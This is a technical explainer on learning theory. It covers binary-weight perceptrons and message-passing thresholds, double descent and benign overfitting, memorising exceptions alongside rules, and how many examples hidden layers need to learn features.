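One of these students gives the right label for a random example with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π. The n examples are independent, so the student fits all of them with probability (1 − arccos(R)/π)ⁿ.

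Finally, multiply the two. With n = αd, the expected number of wrong students at overlap R that fit the data is about

exp{ d · [S(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)] }.

The first term in the square brackets is positive and the second is negative. The expected number vanishes as d grows if their sum is negative, that is, when α exceeds S(R) / [−ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)]. To eliminate all the wrong students, α must exceed this ratio at every R.

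| Overlap R | Wrong weights | Error rate | Number of students | Examples per weight needed to remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2^(1.00d) | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 2^(0.81d) | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 25% | 2^(0.61d) | 1.448 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 14% | 2^(0.29d) | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 2^(0.045d) | 0.68 |

The students near R = 0.7 are the hardest to eliminate. With 100 weights, about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ students have exactly 15 wrong, which corresponds to R = 0.7. The expected number of these that still fit all the examples is about 53,000 after 100 examples and 0.02 after 150.

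The last row of the table shows why the error jumps. The students closest to the teacher are ruled out before those near R = 0.7, whereas they last longest when the weights are real numbers. This happens because there are few of them and, due to the square root, they make many mistakes for their distance. A student with one wrong weight has an error of about 2/(π√d), so it fits αd examples with a probability of about e^(−2α√d/π). There are only d such students, and for large d this probability is far smaller than 1/d. By the time the students near R = 0.7 are ruled out, the ones between them and the teacher already have been, so the error drops to zero without passing through intermediate values.

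The calculation gives 1.448 instead of 1.249 because it averages over data sets. Lyuu and Rivin showed that the expected number of wrong students grows exponentially for any α up to 1.448, so no refinement of the same count can give a lower value. Between the two values, a typical data set leaves no wrong students, but rare data sets dominate the average, as they do in the simple estimate of the ±1 perceptron's storage capacity.

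Perfect generalisation is impossible below α = 1, because the teacher has 2ᵈ possible settings and n labels can distinguish at most 2ⁿ of them. The perceptron needs about 25% more examples than this minimum because the labels become partly predictable as it learns. Once a student can predict the next label with 75% accuracy, that label provides at most 0.81 bits of information. Up to the jump, the labels provide an average of about 0.8 bits each.

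The minimum amount of data is enough if the labels stay unpredictable until that point. Barbier and colleagues studied a teacher that outputs +1 when the absolute value of its weighted sum exceeds a threshold. With the threshold chosen so that both labels are equally common, even the best possible test error is no better than guessing up to α = 1, then drops to zero above it.

### What efficient algorithms can find

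At α = 1.4, only one student with ±1 weights fits the data. A computer could in principle find it by trying all 2ᵈ settings of the weights, but for d = 1,000 that is about 10³⁰¹ settings. Finding it in practice would require a much more efficient algorithm, if one exists.

The best-understood candidate is approximate message passing. For each weight, the algorithm keeps an estimate, between −1 and +1, of that weight's average over all students that fit the training examples. In every round it computes the weighted sums that these estimates imply for the examples, compares them with the labels and corrects the estimates. When d is large, a short set of equations called state evolution predicts the overlap with the teacher after each round. Starting from no overlap, the algorithm improves until it reaches a fixed point of these equations. According to Barbier and colleagues, this point matches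 the teacher only if α is above about 1.493. Below that, the algorithm stops with some of the weights still wrong. With 1,000 weights and about 1,250 to 1,490 examples, therefore, the data determine the rule but message passing fails to find it.

A simplified model from Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, makes it clear how an algorithm can get stuck. The training is very noisy, so it needs many examples to compensate, and only the product a = βα matters, where β is small when the noise is strong. Training then settles at a minimum of

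f(R) = a · arccos(R)/π − S(R).

The first term favours students with few errors. The second favours overlaps shared by many students, since noisy training reaches those more often. The teacher, at R = 1, always has f = 0. Kinzel reports that a second minimum is lower than this up to a = 1.69 and persists as a local minimum up to a = 2.08. At a = 1.69 the formula puts this second minimum at R ≈ 0.58, where the error is 30%, so a student that always reached the lowest minimum would jump from there to zero error. A student that starts with no knowledge of the teacher stays in the local minimum until a = 2.08, where its error is still about 19%. Physicists call such a state metastable, as when supercooled water stays liquid below its freezing point.

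Györgyi had already found the value 1.493 in 1990, but he attached no physical or algorithmic meaning to it. Other early work argued that metastable states persist up to at least 1.628 and might block algorithms that sample students at random. Later analysis of message passing showed that perfect generalisation is efficiently achievable well below that value. The gap between the thresholds remains with more classes. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) found that both thresholds roughly double for three classes, because the student then has to recover two independent sets of ±1 teacher weights.

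Nobody has proved that the gap is unavoidable. Barbier and colleagues tended to think that no efficient algorithm beats message passing in the gap, and in 2025 Benedetti and colleagues still knew of none. The review *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) cites evidence that a broad range of related algorithms cannot do better. It also discusses an exception, a puzzle whose equations specify whether sums are even or odd. Message passing fails on this puzzle, but ordinary elimination of variables solves it quickly.

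Another exception is recovering a signal from the sizes of its measurements without their signs. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) shows that a method based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, needs fewer noiseless measurements for this than message passing does. Such methods rely on exact algebraic relations, and *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) notes that even a tiny amount of noise breaks them. A perceptron's labels supply at most one bit each, so they probably don't contain enough precise structure for a lattice method to work.

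Benedetti and colleagues replaced the perceptron's single step with a square wave, so that the label alternates between +1 and −1 as the weighted sum grows. As the alternation gets faster, the number of examples needed to determine the teacher approaches the minimum of one per weight, while the number that message passing needs grows without limit. Part of the reason is that algorithms lose a useful starting point. For an ordinary perceptron, the average of all inputs labelled +1 points towards the teacher's weights, but with fast alternation this average contains almost no information about the teacher. Benedetti and colleagues suggest that such networks might be useful in cryptography.

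Below the jump, an algorithm can at best find some student that fits the data. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) lists four heuristic algorithms that can do this, or find the teacher when it is the only solution, except when α is between about 1.0 and 1.5. Most students that fit are isolated, as they are with coin-toss labels, but the algorithms end up in rare, dense clusters of solutions whose generalisation error is lower than that of typical students. A calculation for the random student can therefore overestimate the error of the students that real algorithms find.

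When the labels are coin tosses, with no teacher to find, solutions exist up to the storage capacity of about α = 0.833. Message-passing heuristics find them up to about 0.74, but until recently the best proven guarantee reached only 0.327. *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* (Zhang and Li, 2026) analyses an algorithm that lets the weights vary between −1 and +1, pushes them as far as the examples allow in a random direction, freezes those that reach ±1 and repeats with the rest. The paper's numerical evaluation indicates that the algorithm succeeds at α = 0.60.

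With more data, a standard, efficient algorithm can recover a ±1 teacher exactly. It trains a maximum-margin student with real-valued weights and then replaces each weight by its sign. If the inputs have no preferred direction, neither does the student's deviation from the teacher, so the number of wrong signs can be calculated from the angle between student and teacher. For 1,000 weights, one sign would be wrong on average at five examples per weight, and at seven the chance of any wrong sign is below 1%. Seven examples per weight is nearly five times what message passing needs.

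### Recovering the rule as a way to extrapolate

The jump to zero matters for extrapolation because the student then has the teacher's weights. Suppose every training input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. These inputs all lie on the 2ᵈ corners of a cube, and an input such as (0.3, −250, 17, …) is far outside it. A student that has recovered the teacher's weights still labels this input correctly if the teacher's rule applies there, which the training data did not test.

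A student can have zero generalisation error and still fail to extrapolate. Suppose the teacher has weights (1, 1, 1), so it outputs the majority of three inputs, and the student has weights (1.1, 1, 0.9). They agree on all eight corners of the cube, so the student's generalisation error is zero. But for the input (10, 0, −11), the teacher's weighted sum is −1 and the student's is 1.1, so their labels differ. More examples from the corners would not reveal this difference. Knowing that all weights are ±1 would rule this student out, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the data.

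The labels must also be free of noise for the error to jump to zero. Barbier and colleagues derive a condition for the fraction of wrong weights to go to zero at a fixed sample ratio, which typically fails when the labels are noisy. For real-valued weights, the error declines smoothly even without noise, so some angle between student and teacher always remains.

If any angle remains between the two weight vectors, the student is wrong on the input w* − w, their difference after each is scaled to length 1. For any R below 1, even 0.999999, the teacher's weighted sum on this input is 1 − R, which is positive, and the student's is R − 1, which is negative.

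The effect of the remaining angle depends on the direction of the new inputs but not on their distance from the origin, because multiplying an input by 1,000 multiplies the teacher's and student's weighted sums by 1,000 and leaves the labels unchanged. If a student has a 1% error on normally distributed inputs, and later inputs vary ten times as much in the one direction in which its weights are off, its error rises to 9.7%. With a hundredfold stretch, it rises to 40%. A tenfold stretch in a randomly chosen direction would hardly matter if the network has a thousand inputs. More data from the original distribution helps because the teacher is a perceptron everywhere, so a smaller angle is an improvement in every direction. To keep the error at 1% under the hundredfold stretch, the angle must be 100 times smaller, which takes about 100 times as many examples.

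## What happens when the network has enough weights to fit noise and exceptions?

A linear unit can recover its teacher exactly, unlike a perceptron with real-valued weights, because its labels are numerical and each noiseless label gives an exact equation for the weights. With d inputs and no bias, d examples in general position therefore determine all d weights. Krogh and Hertz (1990), in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, calculated how the unit's error changes during gradient descent from zero weights. They measured error as the squared difference from the teacher's output, scaled so that an untrained unit has an error of 1. After long training, the error is 1 − α when the sample ratio α is below 1, and zero when α is above 1.

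Below α = 1, the n training inputs span only n of the d dimensions. Gradient descent never changes the weights in the other d − n dimensions, so the unit learns nothing about the teacher there.

Learning becomes very slow near α = 1. Learning time is proportional to 1/(√α − 1)², so a unit with 1.1 examples per weight needs about 72 times as long as one with 2. When n is close to d, there is nearly always some direction in which the training inputs barely vary. A wrong weight in that direction hardly affects the training error, so gradient descent corrects it slowly.

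The same directions make the unit very sensitive to noise. Krogh and Hertz added random noise to the weight updates and found that the error grows without limit as α falls towards 1, in proportion to 1/(√α − 1). Noise in the labels has a similar effect. For example, if a unit with one weight is trained on one example, with an input of 0.01 and a label that is off by 0.1, an exact fit makes the weight wrong by 10.

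### More data can make predictions worse

When n is smaller than d and many weight settings fit the data exactly, gradient descent from zero arrives at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated its error for large n and d. In the simplest case, the inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. The true rule is linear, its squared weights add up to r², and the labels contain noise with variance σ². The expected squared difference from the true rule is then

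σ² · d/(n − d) for n above d, and

r² · (1 − n/d) + σ² · n/(d − n) for n below d.

The r² term comes from the part of the rule that the examples don't cover, and the σ² terms come from fitting the noise. With d = 100, the error is σ² at n = 200 and 10σ² at n = 110. For normally distributed inputs, the exact average at n = 110 is 11.1σ², so the large-d formula is a little low there. At n = 50, the error is r²/2 + σ², because the unit misses half of the rule and fitting the noise adds as much error as it does at n = 200.

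Suppose r² = 4σ², so a unit that always outputs zero has an error of 4σ². The second column below gives the error of least squares, using the minimum-norm solution when n is below d. The third gives the error of ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, with the penalty set to its best value. Both errors are in units of σ².

| Examples (d = 100) | No penalty | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
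| 10 | 3.71 | 3.69 |
| 50 | 3.00 | 2.56 |
| 90 | 9.40 | 1.72 |
| 110 | 10.00 | 1.42 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, the error falls until n = 50, rises to a peak, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. It takes more than 133 examples to bring the error back below its value at n = 50. Between 75 and 125 examples, the trained unit is worse than one that always outputs zero. More data is harmful here only because the unit has to fit all of it exactly. With the best penalty, the error falls steadily. Hastie and colleagues show that a nearly equally good penalty can be found by cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out some of the training data and predicts it.

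Researchers more often describe double descent with the data fixed and the number of weights growing. The peak is again where the network has just enough weights for an exact fit. Beyond that point there are many exact fits, and the minimum-norm solution can spread the noise over more weights. Suppose the one-weight example had a second input equal to 1. The minimum-norm solution would then make the first weight wrong by only 0.001 and the second by 0.1.

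With isotropic inputs, this second descent brings little benefit. As d grows with n and r² fixed, the minimum-norm solution captures less and less of the rule, and its error approaches that of always outputting zero. If the inputs are instead many noisy measurements of a few underlying quantities on which the label depends, each additional input provides more information about those quantities. Hastie and colleagues found that in this model the error can keep falling as inputs are added, and that with enough inputs the best penalty is zero.

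### When fitting the noise does little harm

Standard image classifiers can exactly fit a training set with many wrong labels and still predict fairly well on new images. This observation motivated *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019), which determines when the minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. This depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction.

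Sort the directions by variance, v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ …, and set aside the k largest. Two quantities describe the rest:

r_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …) / v_{k+1}

R_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …)² / (v_{k+1}² + v_{k+2}² + …).

Both are effective counts of the remaining directions, and both equal the actual number if the remaining variances are all the same. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The error from fitting the noise is then, up to constant factors,

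σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

For this to be small, the data must have few strong directions compared with the number of examples, n, and very many weak ones. The total variance divided by the largest variance must also be small compared with n, or the solution may lose much of the rule.

For example, take 1,000 examples with 10 strong directions of variance 1, which carry the rule, and 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.0005. The two terms are 10/1,000 and 1,000/100,000, so fitting all the noise adds about 0.02σ² to the error on new inputs. The increase is small because each example has its own pattern in the weak directions, nearly perpendicular to every other example's. The solution uses these patterns to store the noise in each label. A new input has a different pattern, so it picks up very little of the stored noise. The weak directions also act like a ridge penalty and shrink the learned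 rule by about 5%.

Overfitting can become harmful if the number or variance of the weak directions changes. With only 2,000 weak directions, the formula for n below d gives an error of about σ² from the noise alone. With 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.05, there are enough to absorb the noise, but their total variance is 5,000. This is so large that the solution also memorises most of the rule as individual examples, which shrinks the learned rule to about a sixth of its proper size.

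In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) report similar behaviour in a small experiment. They trained regression models on noisy points from a curve and gave each point extra random inputs of its own. Without these extra inputs, the model's fitted curve bent wildly to pass through every point. With extra inputs of size 0.0001, the model learned the true curve and added a narrow spike at each training point. At 0.001, it relied on the extra inputs so much that it only partly learned the curve.

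Bartlett and colleagues also found that when the number of dimensions is infinite and the distribution stays fixed, overfitting is benign only under narrow conditions. If the variance of the inputs along the kth principal direction falls as k^(−a) · ln(k+1)^(−b), overfitting is benign only if a is exactly 1 and b is greater than 1. Benign overfitting occurs much more widely when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. A very wide network in the kernel regime resembles this second case, but the theorem assumes that the inputs are built from independent components, so it does not cover such a network.

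Later work gives reason to doubt that overfitting is entirely harmless in practice. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) reports that many methods, including deep networks used in practice, fall into an intermediate regime where fitting noise does lasting but limited damage. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to solutions that minimise other measures of weight size and shows that whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the inputs are normally distributed.

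Benign overfitting is benign only for inputs from the training distribution. In the example with 100,000 weak directions, half of the 0.02σ² comes from noise stored in those directions. If later inputs have ten times the standard deviation there, this half grows a hundredfold, from 0.01σ² to σ². The increase would not show up on a test set from the original distribution.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

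In studies of benign overfitting, the stored labels are errors, so forgetting them would help. But some labels that follow no rule are worth remembering, such as irregular verb forms or the names of capital cities. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies networks that must both learn a rule and memorise exceptions. Each input consists of d independent normal variables. An example is a "rule" with probability 1 − p, in which case a teacher perceptron sets its label, and otherwise it is a "fact", labelled by a coin toss. The student network's training data doesn't mark which examples are facts.

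The generalisation error measures the student's mistakes on test examples labelled by the teacher, and the memorisation error is the fraction of facts in the training set that the student gets wrong. A student with exactly the teacher's weights would have a generalisation error of zero and a memorisation error of 50%, because the facts have random labels that match the teacher's half of the time.

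The three kinds of student are a linear model, a random-features model and kernel regression. The random-features model gets closer to kernel regression as it gains features. All three minimise a loss on the training labels plus a penalty λ on large weights. The loss is either the squared error or the hinge loss, which is zero for examples on the correct side of the boundary by a large enough margin.

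A moderate penalty helps the student learn the rule but makes it worse at recalling facts. Many examples support the rule, so the student can fit it with modest weights, but only one example supports each fact. If the penalty is very small, the student fits the facts by moving its weights away from the teacher's. A larger penalty limits this movement, so the student leaves some facts unfitted. A linear student cannot avoid this trade-off because it must use the same d weights for both the rule and the facts.

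A kernel can separate the two jobs. The kernels in this analysis depend only on the overlap ρ between two inputs, which is their dot product divided by d. In high dimensions, two different random inputs have an overlap close to 0, while an input has an overlap of about 1 with itself. Only two numbers about the kernel K therefore matter:

A = K′(0) and B = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0).

A is the strength of the kernel's linear part, which works like a linear student. B is the strength of everything else, which contributes almost nothing unless the input is one of the training inputs, so it works like a lookup table. On fresh inputs, a kernel student with squared loss predicts exactly as a linear student with the penalty (λ + B)/A would. Farné and colleagues found that the best value of this combined penalty is

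π / (2(1 − p)²) − 1,

which is 0.94 when 10% of the examples are facts.

If B/A is 0.94, the student needs no explicit penalty. With λ close to zero, its linear part learns the rule as well as any of these students can with squared loss, and its lookup part stores every fact. If B/A is smaller, the student needs a positive λ to learn the rule this well, and it then fails to store some facts. If B/A is larger, it stores every fact but learns the rule less well, even with no explicit penalty. The formulas give the following errors for squared loss with 10% facts and 2.22 examples per input. The erf and ReLU kernels are the limits of random-features models with those activation functions (erf is S-shaped, like tanh), and the Gaussian kernel's width is set to give the right B/A.

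| Student | B/A | Generalisation error, λ near 0 | Facts wrong, λ near 0 | Generalisation error, best λ for the rule | Facts wrong, best λ for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 22.9% | 20% | 20.8% | 24% |
| erf kernel | 0.09 | 22.1% | 0% | 20.8% | 17% |
| ReLU kernel | 0.36 | 21.2% | 0% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.94 | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

The Bayes-optimal generalisation error for this data is 20.1%, so the Gaussian kernel's error is less than one percentage point above the optimum. The ideal ratio also depends on the share of facts and rises to 1.45 when 20% of the examples are facts. It doesn't depend on the number of examples.

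With the hinge loss, no kernel achieves both the best generalisation error and perfect recall, but some come very close. A linear student with this loss can fit every label up to a maximum sample ratio, which depends on the share of facts (examples with random labels). The maximum is 2 when all the examples are facts, as in Gardner's calculation, and about 3.8 when 10% are. It grows without limit as the share of facts falls to zero.

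A kernel student that stores facts can still learn the rule as it gets more data, but it does so slowly. With squared loss, its generalisation error falls as 1/√α for every kernel and penalty, whereas the Bayes-optimal error falls as 1/α. When 10% of the examples are facts and there are 100 examples per input, the errors are about 3.1% and 0.7% respectively. Numerical results suggest that the error falls no faster with hinge loss. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can reach the 1/α rate while also remembering the facts, but suggest that one with trained hidden features might.

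They also built a version of the task from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts, 20% of the training set, were pictures of cars with coin-toss labels. Kernel regression on these images showed the same trade-off, but no kernel width was best for both jobs. The width that gave the lowest test error with almost no penalty differed from the best width with a tuned penalty. Two kernels with the same A and B also performed differently, so these two numbers no longer fully describe a kernel when the inputs have the structure of real images.

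In a second experiment, they trained convolutional networks with two and four layers on 6,144 images, including 1,228 cars. After training each network without a penalty, they froze its hidden features and refitted only the output weights with many different penalties. With random hidden features, the penalty that gave the best results on cats and dogs left the network unable to fit many of the cars' labels. Training the two-layer network reduced both the test error and the error on the cars' labels, but didn't remove the trade-off between them. The four-layer network still fit every car label at the penalty with the lowest test error.

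This result is encouraging, but the task is easier than the theoretical one because all the facts are cars, so a network with trained features can recognise that an image is a fact before looking up its label. In the theoretical model, facts and rule examples come from the same distribution and look alike. Farné and colleagues also say that the experiment doesn't show whether depth itself made the difference.

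An exception can also interfere with the rule more systematically. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) studies transitive inference, such as concluding that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B above C, when the training data include an exception to the ordering. Kernel ridge regression can learn both the order and the exception, but the exception makes good generalisation depend on how the items are represented. Language models fine-tuned on ordered relations also followed the general rule and made the kinds of systematic mistakes the theory predicted.

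### From stored examples to general features

An earlier experiment shows a very small network changing from storing examples to learning general features as its dataset grows. Henighan, Carter and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published it in January 2023 as *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. The network had 10,000 inputs, about ten of which were active in a typical example. It had to compress each example into two hidden units and then reconstruct it, so the inputs served as the labels and there was no label noise.

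With few examples, the network gave each one its own direction in the plane of the two hidden units, and the directions formed a regular polygon. The 10,000 input features looked disordered in the same plane. With many, the examples looked disordered and five of the features formed a pentagon. The network barely represented the other 9,995. The polygon began to break down at about 700 examples, and the pentagon appeared at about 5,000. Between those sizes, the error on new examples rose before it fell, as in double descent. The network had no label noise to fit, but two units cannot hold 10,000 features, so some error was unavoidable.

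The independent researcher Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment and found the same three stages, but the changes between them came at about 100 and 20,000 examples. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the difference, so the exact sizes don't mean much. Jermyn also varied how often each feature was active. In networks with two hidden units, general features appeared once each feature had occurred about ten times in the data, however rare it was. Changing the penalty on the weights did not affect this threshold. If that holds more widely, the amount of data needed depends on the rarest feature that matters, and the total number of examples can be a misleading guide to whether there is enough.

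Repeating an example can bring memorisation back. In a run with 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times, the network stored four of the five general features, and stored the repeated example in place of the fifth feature.

### Exceptions that hide a wrong rule

Bayat and colleagues considered what happens when, unlike in the cases so far, the rule that most examples follow is wrong. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and in 90% of the training pictures the cows are on grass and the camels are on sand. The background is a spurious feature: it predicts the label in training but not in general. Only the other 10% of pictures, such as those of cows on sand, contradict the background rule.

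Bayat and colleagues modelled this with a linear classifier that has one input for the animal and one for the background. The background input is five times as strong, so the classifier learns to use it first. It then gets the exceptions wrong and has to shift weight from the background input to the animal input to reduce the training error. In the end, it classifies new pictures correctly whatever the background.

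The outcome changes if each picture also has its own random details, because the classifier can use them to memorise the exceptions, just as the minimum-norm solution uses weak directions to store noise. Once it has fitted the exceptions, the training error is close to zero, so further training does little to make it use the animal. Bayat and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the strength of the background and the number of random details, the classifier's prediction for a new picture depends on the background alone.

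Such a classifier is right about 90% of the time on new pictures from the training distribution. If cows and camels are equally common on both backgrounds, it is right only half the time, although each of these pictures could also have come from the training distribution. Neither its perfect training score nor its 10% average error on a held-out test set shows that it fails on nearly every exception.

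Real datasets show a milder version of the same problem. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird, a network with standard training was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 72.6% on its worst combination of bird and background. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the figures were 95.6% and 47.2%. Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much the prediction for each Waterbirds training picture depended on having that picture in the training set. Predictions for birds on the unusual background depended on it more, as expected if the network had memorised them.

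Their remedy uses predictions from networks that did not train on the example. These networks can't have memorised it, so if they get it wrong, it is probably an exception, and the new training method gives it more influence. This raised the worst-group accuracy to 88.1% on Waterbirds and 90.5% on CelebA. The average accuracy fell to 90.4% and 92.4%, since the background helps on pictures like most of those in the training set. These results still required group labels in a validation set to decide when to stop training. Without group labels, the method did about as well on these two datasets, but on CivilComments, a set of online comments, its worst-group accuracy was 68.1%, only slightly above the 67.2% for standard training.

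## How many examples does it take to learn useful features in a hidden layer?

Farné and colleagues suggested that a network with trained hidden features might learn a rule faster than a kernel does. The benefit is easiest to calculate when the label depends on only a few directions in input space. Suppose each input x has d = 100 coordinates and the label is a cubic function of one weighted sum, z = u·x, where u is an unknown unit vector. In the kernel regime, where the hidden features stay nearly fixed, a network needs more than a hundred thousand examples to learn the cubic part well. If the network trains its features, a thousand examples can be enough to find u approximately, and it then mostly has to fit a curve in one variable.

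### Why fixed features need about dᵏ examples

A polynomial of degree k in d inputs has roughly dᵏ/k! coefficients. With 100 inputs and k = 3 there are 176,851, one for each product of up to three inputs. If only z matters, nearly all of the freedom to choose these coefficients separately is unnecessary. A kernel method can't take advantage of that, because its fixed similarity function usually treats the true u like any other direction.

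Suppose the target is z³ − 3z and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d. This target is almost purely cubic: it has practically no correlation with any polynomial of degree two or less. The purely cubic functions on the sphere form a space of 171,600 dimensions. With n examples, kernel regression predicts using a weighted sum of n similarity functions, and the labels affect only the weights. Any n such functions can capture at most a fraction n/171,600 of the target's variance, averaged over all possible directions u. That is less than 6% with 10,000 examples, and capturing 90% takes at least 154,000.

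Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues proved the general result for large d in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019). If n is well above dᵏ but well below dᵏ⁺¹, a kernel method of this kind can at best fit the part of the target with degree k or less. As n grows, the error therefore falls in steps, one for each degree. Adding layers doesn't help, because a fully connected network in the kernel regime has the same kind of kernel whatever its depth.

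### How training can find the direction

A network that trains its hidden weights can first find the input directions that the target depends on, then fit a function of those directions alone. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi proved in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) that this can work for polynomials of degree p that depend on r directions. They subtract the best linear fit from the labels, take one large gradient step on the hidden weights, and then train only the output weights.

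The first gradient step works because the target curves only along the r relevant directions. A hidden unit with random weights w receives a gradient roughly proportional to Hw, where H is the matrix of the target's second derivatives, averaged over the inputs. Hw is therefore a combination of the relevant directions. The step size and weight penalty are set so that this gradient replaces the unit's random starting weights.

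The method needs d²r + drᵖ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 100, r = 1 and p = 3, that is 10,100, compared with 1,000,000 for dᵏ with k = 3. The features can also be reused, so a second task that depends on the same r directions needs only about rᵖ examples, however many inputs there are.

The theorem requires every relevant direction to show up in the target's average curvature. A target of z³ + z² meets this condition, since its second derivative, 6z + 2, averages 2. The second derivative of z³ − 3z is 6z, which averages zero, so the first step cannot detect the relevant direction.

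### Three exponents for one target

Researchers use three exponents to predict how the number of examples needed grows with d. All three have simple definitions when the inputs are independent normal variables.

The information exponent is the lowest degree that appears when the target is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on). These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another. The information exponent of z³ − 3z is 3, but that of z³ is 1 because z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, which includes a degree-1 term.

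Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, showed that this exponent, k, determines how much data one-pass stochastic gradient descent needs. This method uses each example once and adjusts the weights after each one. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs about d examples if k is 1 or 2, and about dᵏ⁻¹ if k is 3 or more.

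Training uses most of the examples to move away from its random starting direction. In 100 dimensions, a random direction has an overlap of about 1/√100 = 0.1 with u. For z³ − 3z, the pull towards u is proportional to the square of the overlap, so it starts at about 0.01, and increasing the overlap by 0.1 takes ten times as many steps as it would with a pull of 0.1. The steps must also be about ten times smaller, or the noise from single examples would outweigh the pull. Together, these two factors raise the number of examples needed from roughly 100 to 10,000. Once the overlap is substantial, learning the rest of the direction takes only about d more examples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves essentially the same lower limit on the number of examples for ordinary one-pass training of a one-hidden-layer network.

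The leap exponent extends the information exponent to targets with several directions. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define it as the largest number of new coordinates the network must learn at once when it learns the target's terms in the best order. With inputs of ±1, the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1 because each term adds one new coordinate, while the single term x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass training takes about d steps for the leap-1 target and about d² for the leap-3 target, and they prove a version of this for a restricted class of targets and a modified training procedure. For a target with one direction, such as z³ − 3z, the leap equals the information exponent.

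Both exponents are for training that uses a label only by multiplying it by some function of the input, as one pass with squared error does. For z³ − 3z, this loses a lot of information. The label has the opposite sign to z when |z| is below √3 and the same sign when it is above, and these contributions cancel exactly in the average of label times z. But a label above 2 occurs only when z is above 2, and a label below −2 only when z is below −2. One can therefore estimate u by keeping only the examples with such labels, about 4.6% of the total, reversing the inputs whose label is negative, and averaging the results. With 1,000 examples, this average has an overlap of about 0.85 with u.

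The generative exponent accounts for such tricks. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines it so that it equals the smallest information exponent obtainable by transforming the labels. For z³ − 3z it is 1. If the generative exponent is k*, efficient algorithms of two broad classes need about d^(k*/2) examples, or d if that is larger, and the paper gives an algorithm that learns from about that many.

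The table shows what each approach predicts for z³ − 3z with 100 inputs. It omits constants and logarithms, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Approach | Relevant quantity | Growth | Examples at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | Degree 3 | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| One pass of gradient descent | Information or leap exponent 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| Best method that only multiplies by the label | Information exponent 3 | d^(3/2) | 1,000 |
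| Best efficient method that may transform the label | Generative exponent 1 | d | 100 |

Ordinary gradient descent can beat the limit for one-pass training by reusing examples. The first step on an example shifts the weights by an amount proportional to its label times its input. When the example is used again, its label has already changed the network's output for it, so the second correction depends nonlinearly on the label. This has a similar effect to transforming the label. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using each batch twice is enough to beat the limits set by the information and leap exponents for many targets. Abbe and colleagues had conjectured that the lowest possible number of examples with reuse was d^(leap/2), which is too pessimistic for z³ − 3z.

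Symmetric targets remain harder. If the label is z², it does not reveal the sign of z, and the generative exponent is 2. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies a single hidden unit trained on this target by gradient descent from a random start. It predicts that the unit begins to find the direction at about 6.0 examples per input, and simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs matched this prediction. The best efficient algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per input. This twelvefold difference does not show up in the exponents, because both counts grow in proportion to d.

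The exponents can mislead in other ways too. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that strong noise can make efficient learning much harder even when the generative exponent is low. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* shows that when there are several directions, looking only at the lowest degree can miss structure that would allow faster learning. Joshi et al., in *Learning Single Index Models via Harmonic Decomposition*, argue that in general no single method may achieve both the smallest sample and the shortest running time.

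### Sparse parity, where partial knowledge is worthless

In the sparse parity problem, the inputs are d random signs and the label is the product of k of them. Any smaller group of inputs is uncorrelated with the label, so when k is 3, a learner that has found two of the relevant inputs can still only guess. Transforming the label doesn't help, because any function of a two-valued label only rescales and shifts it.

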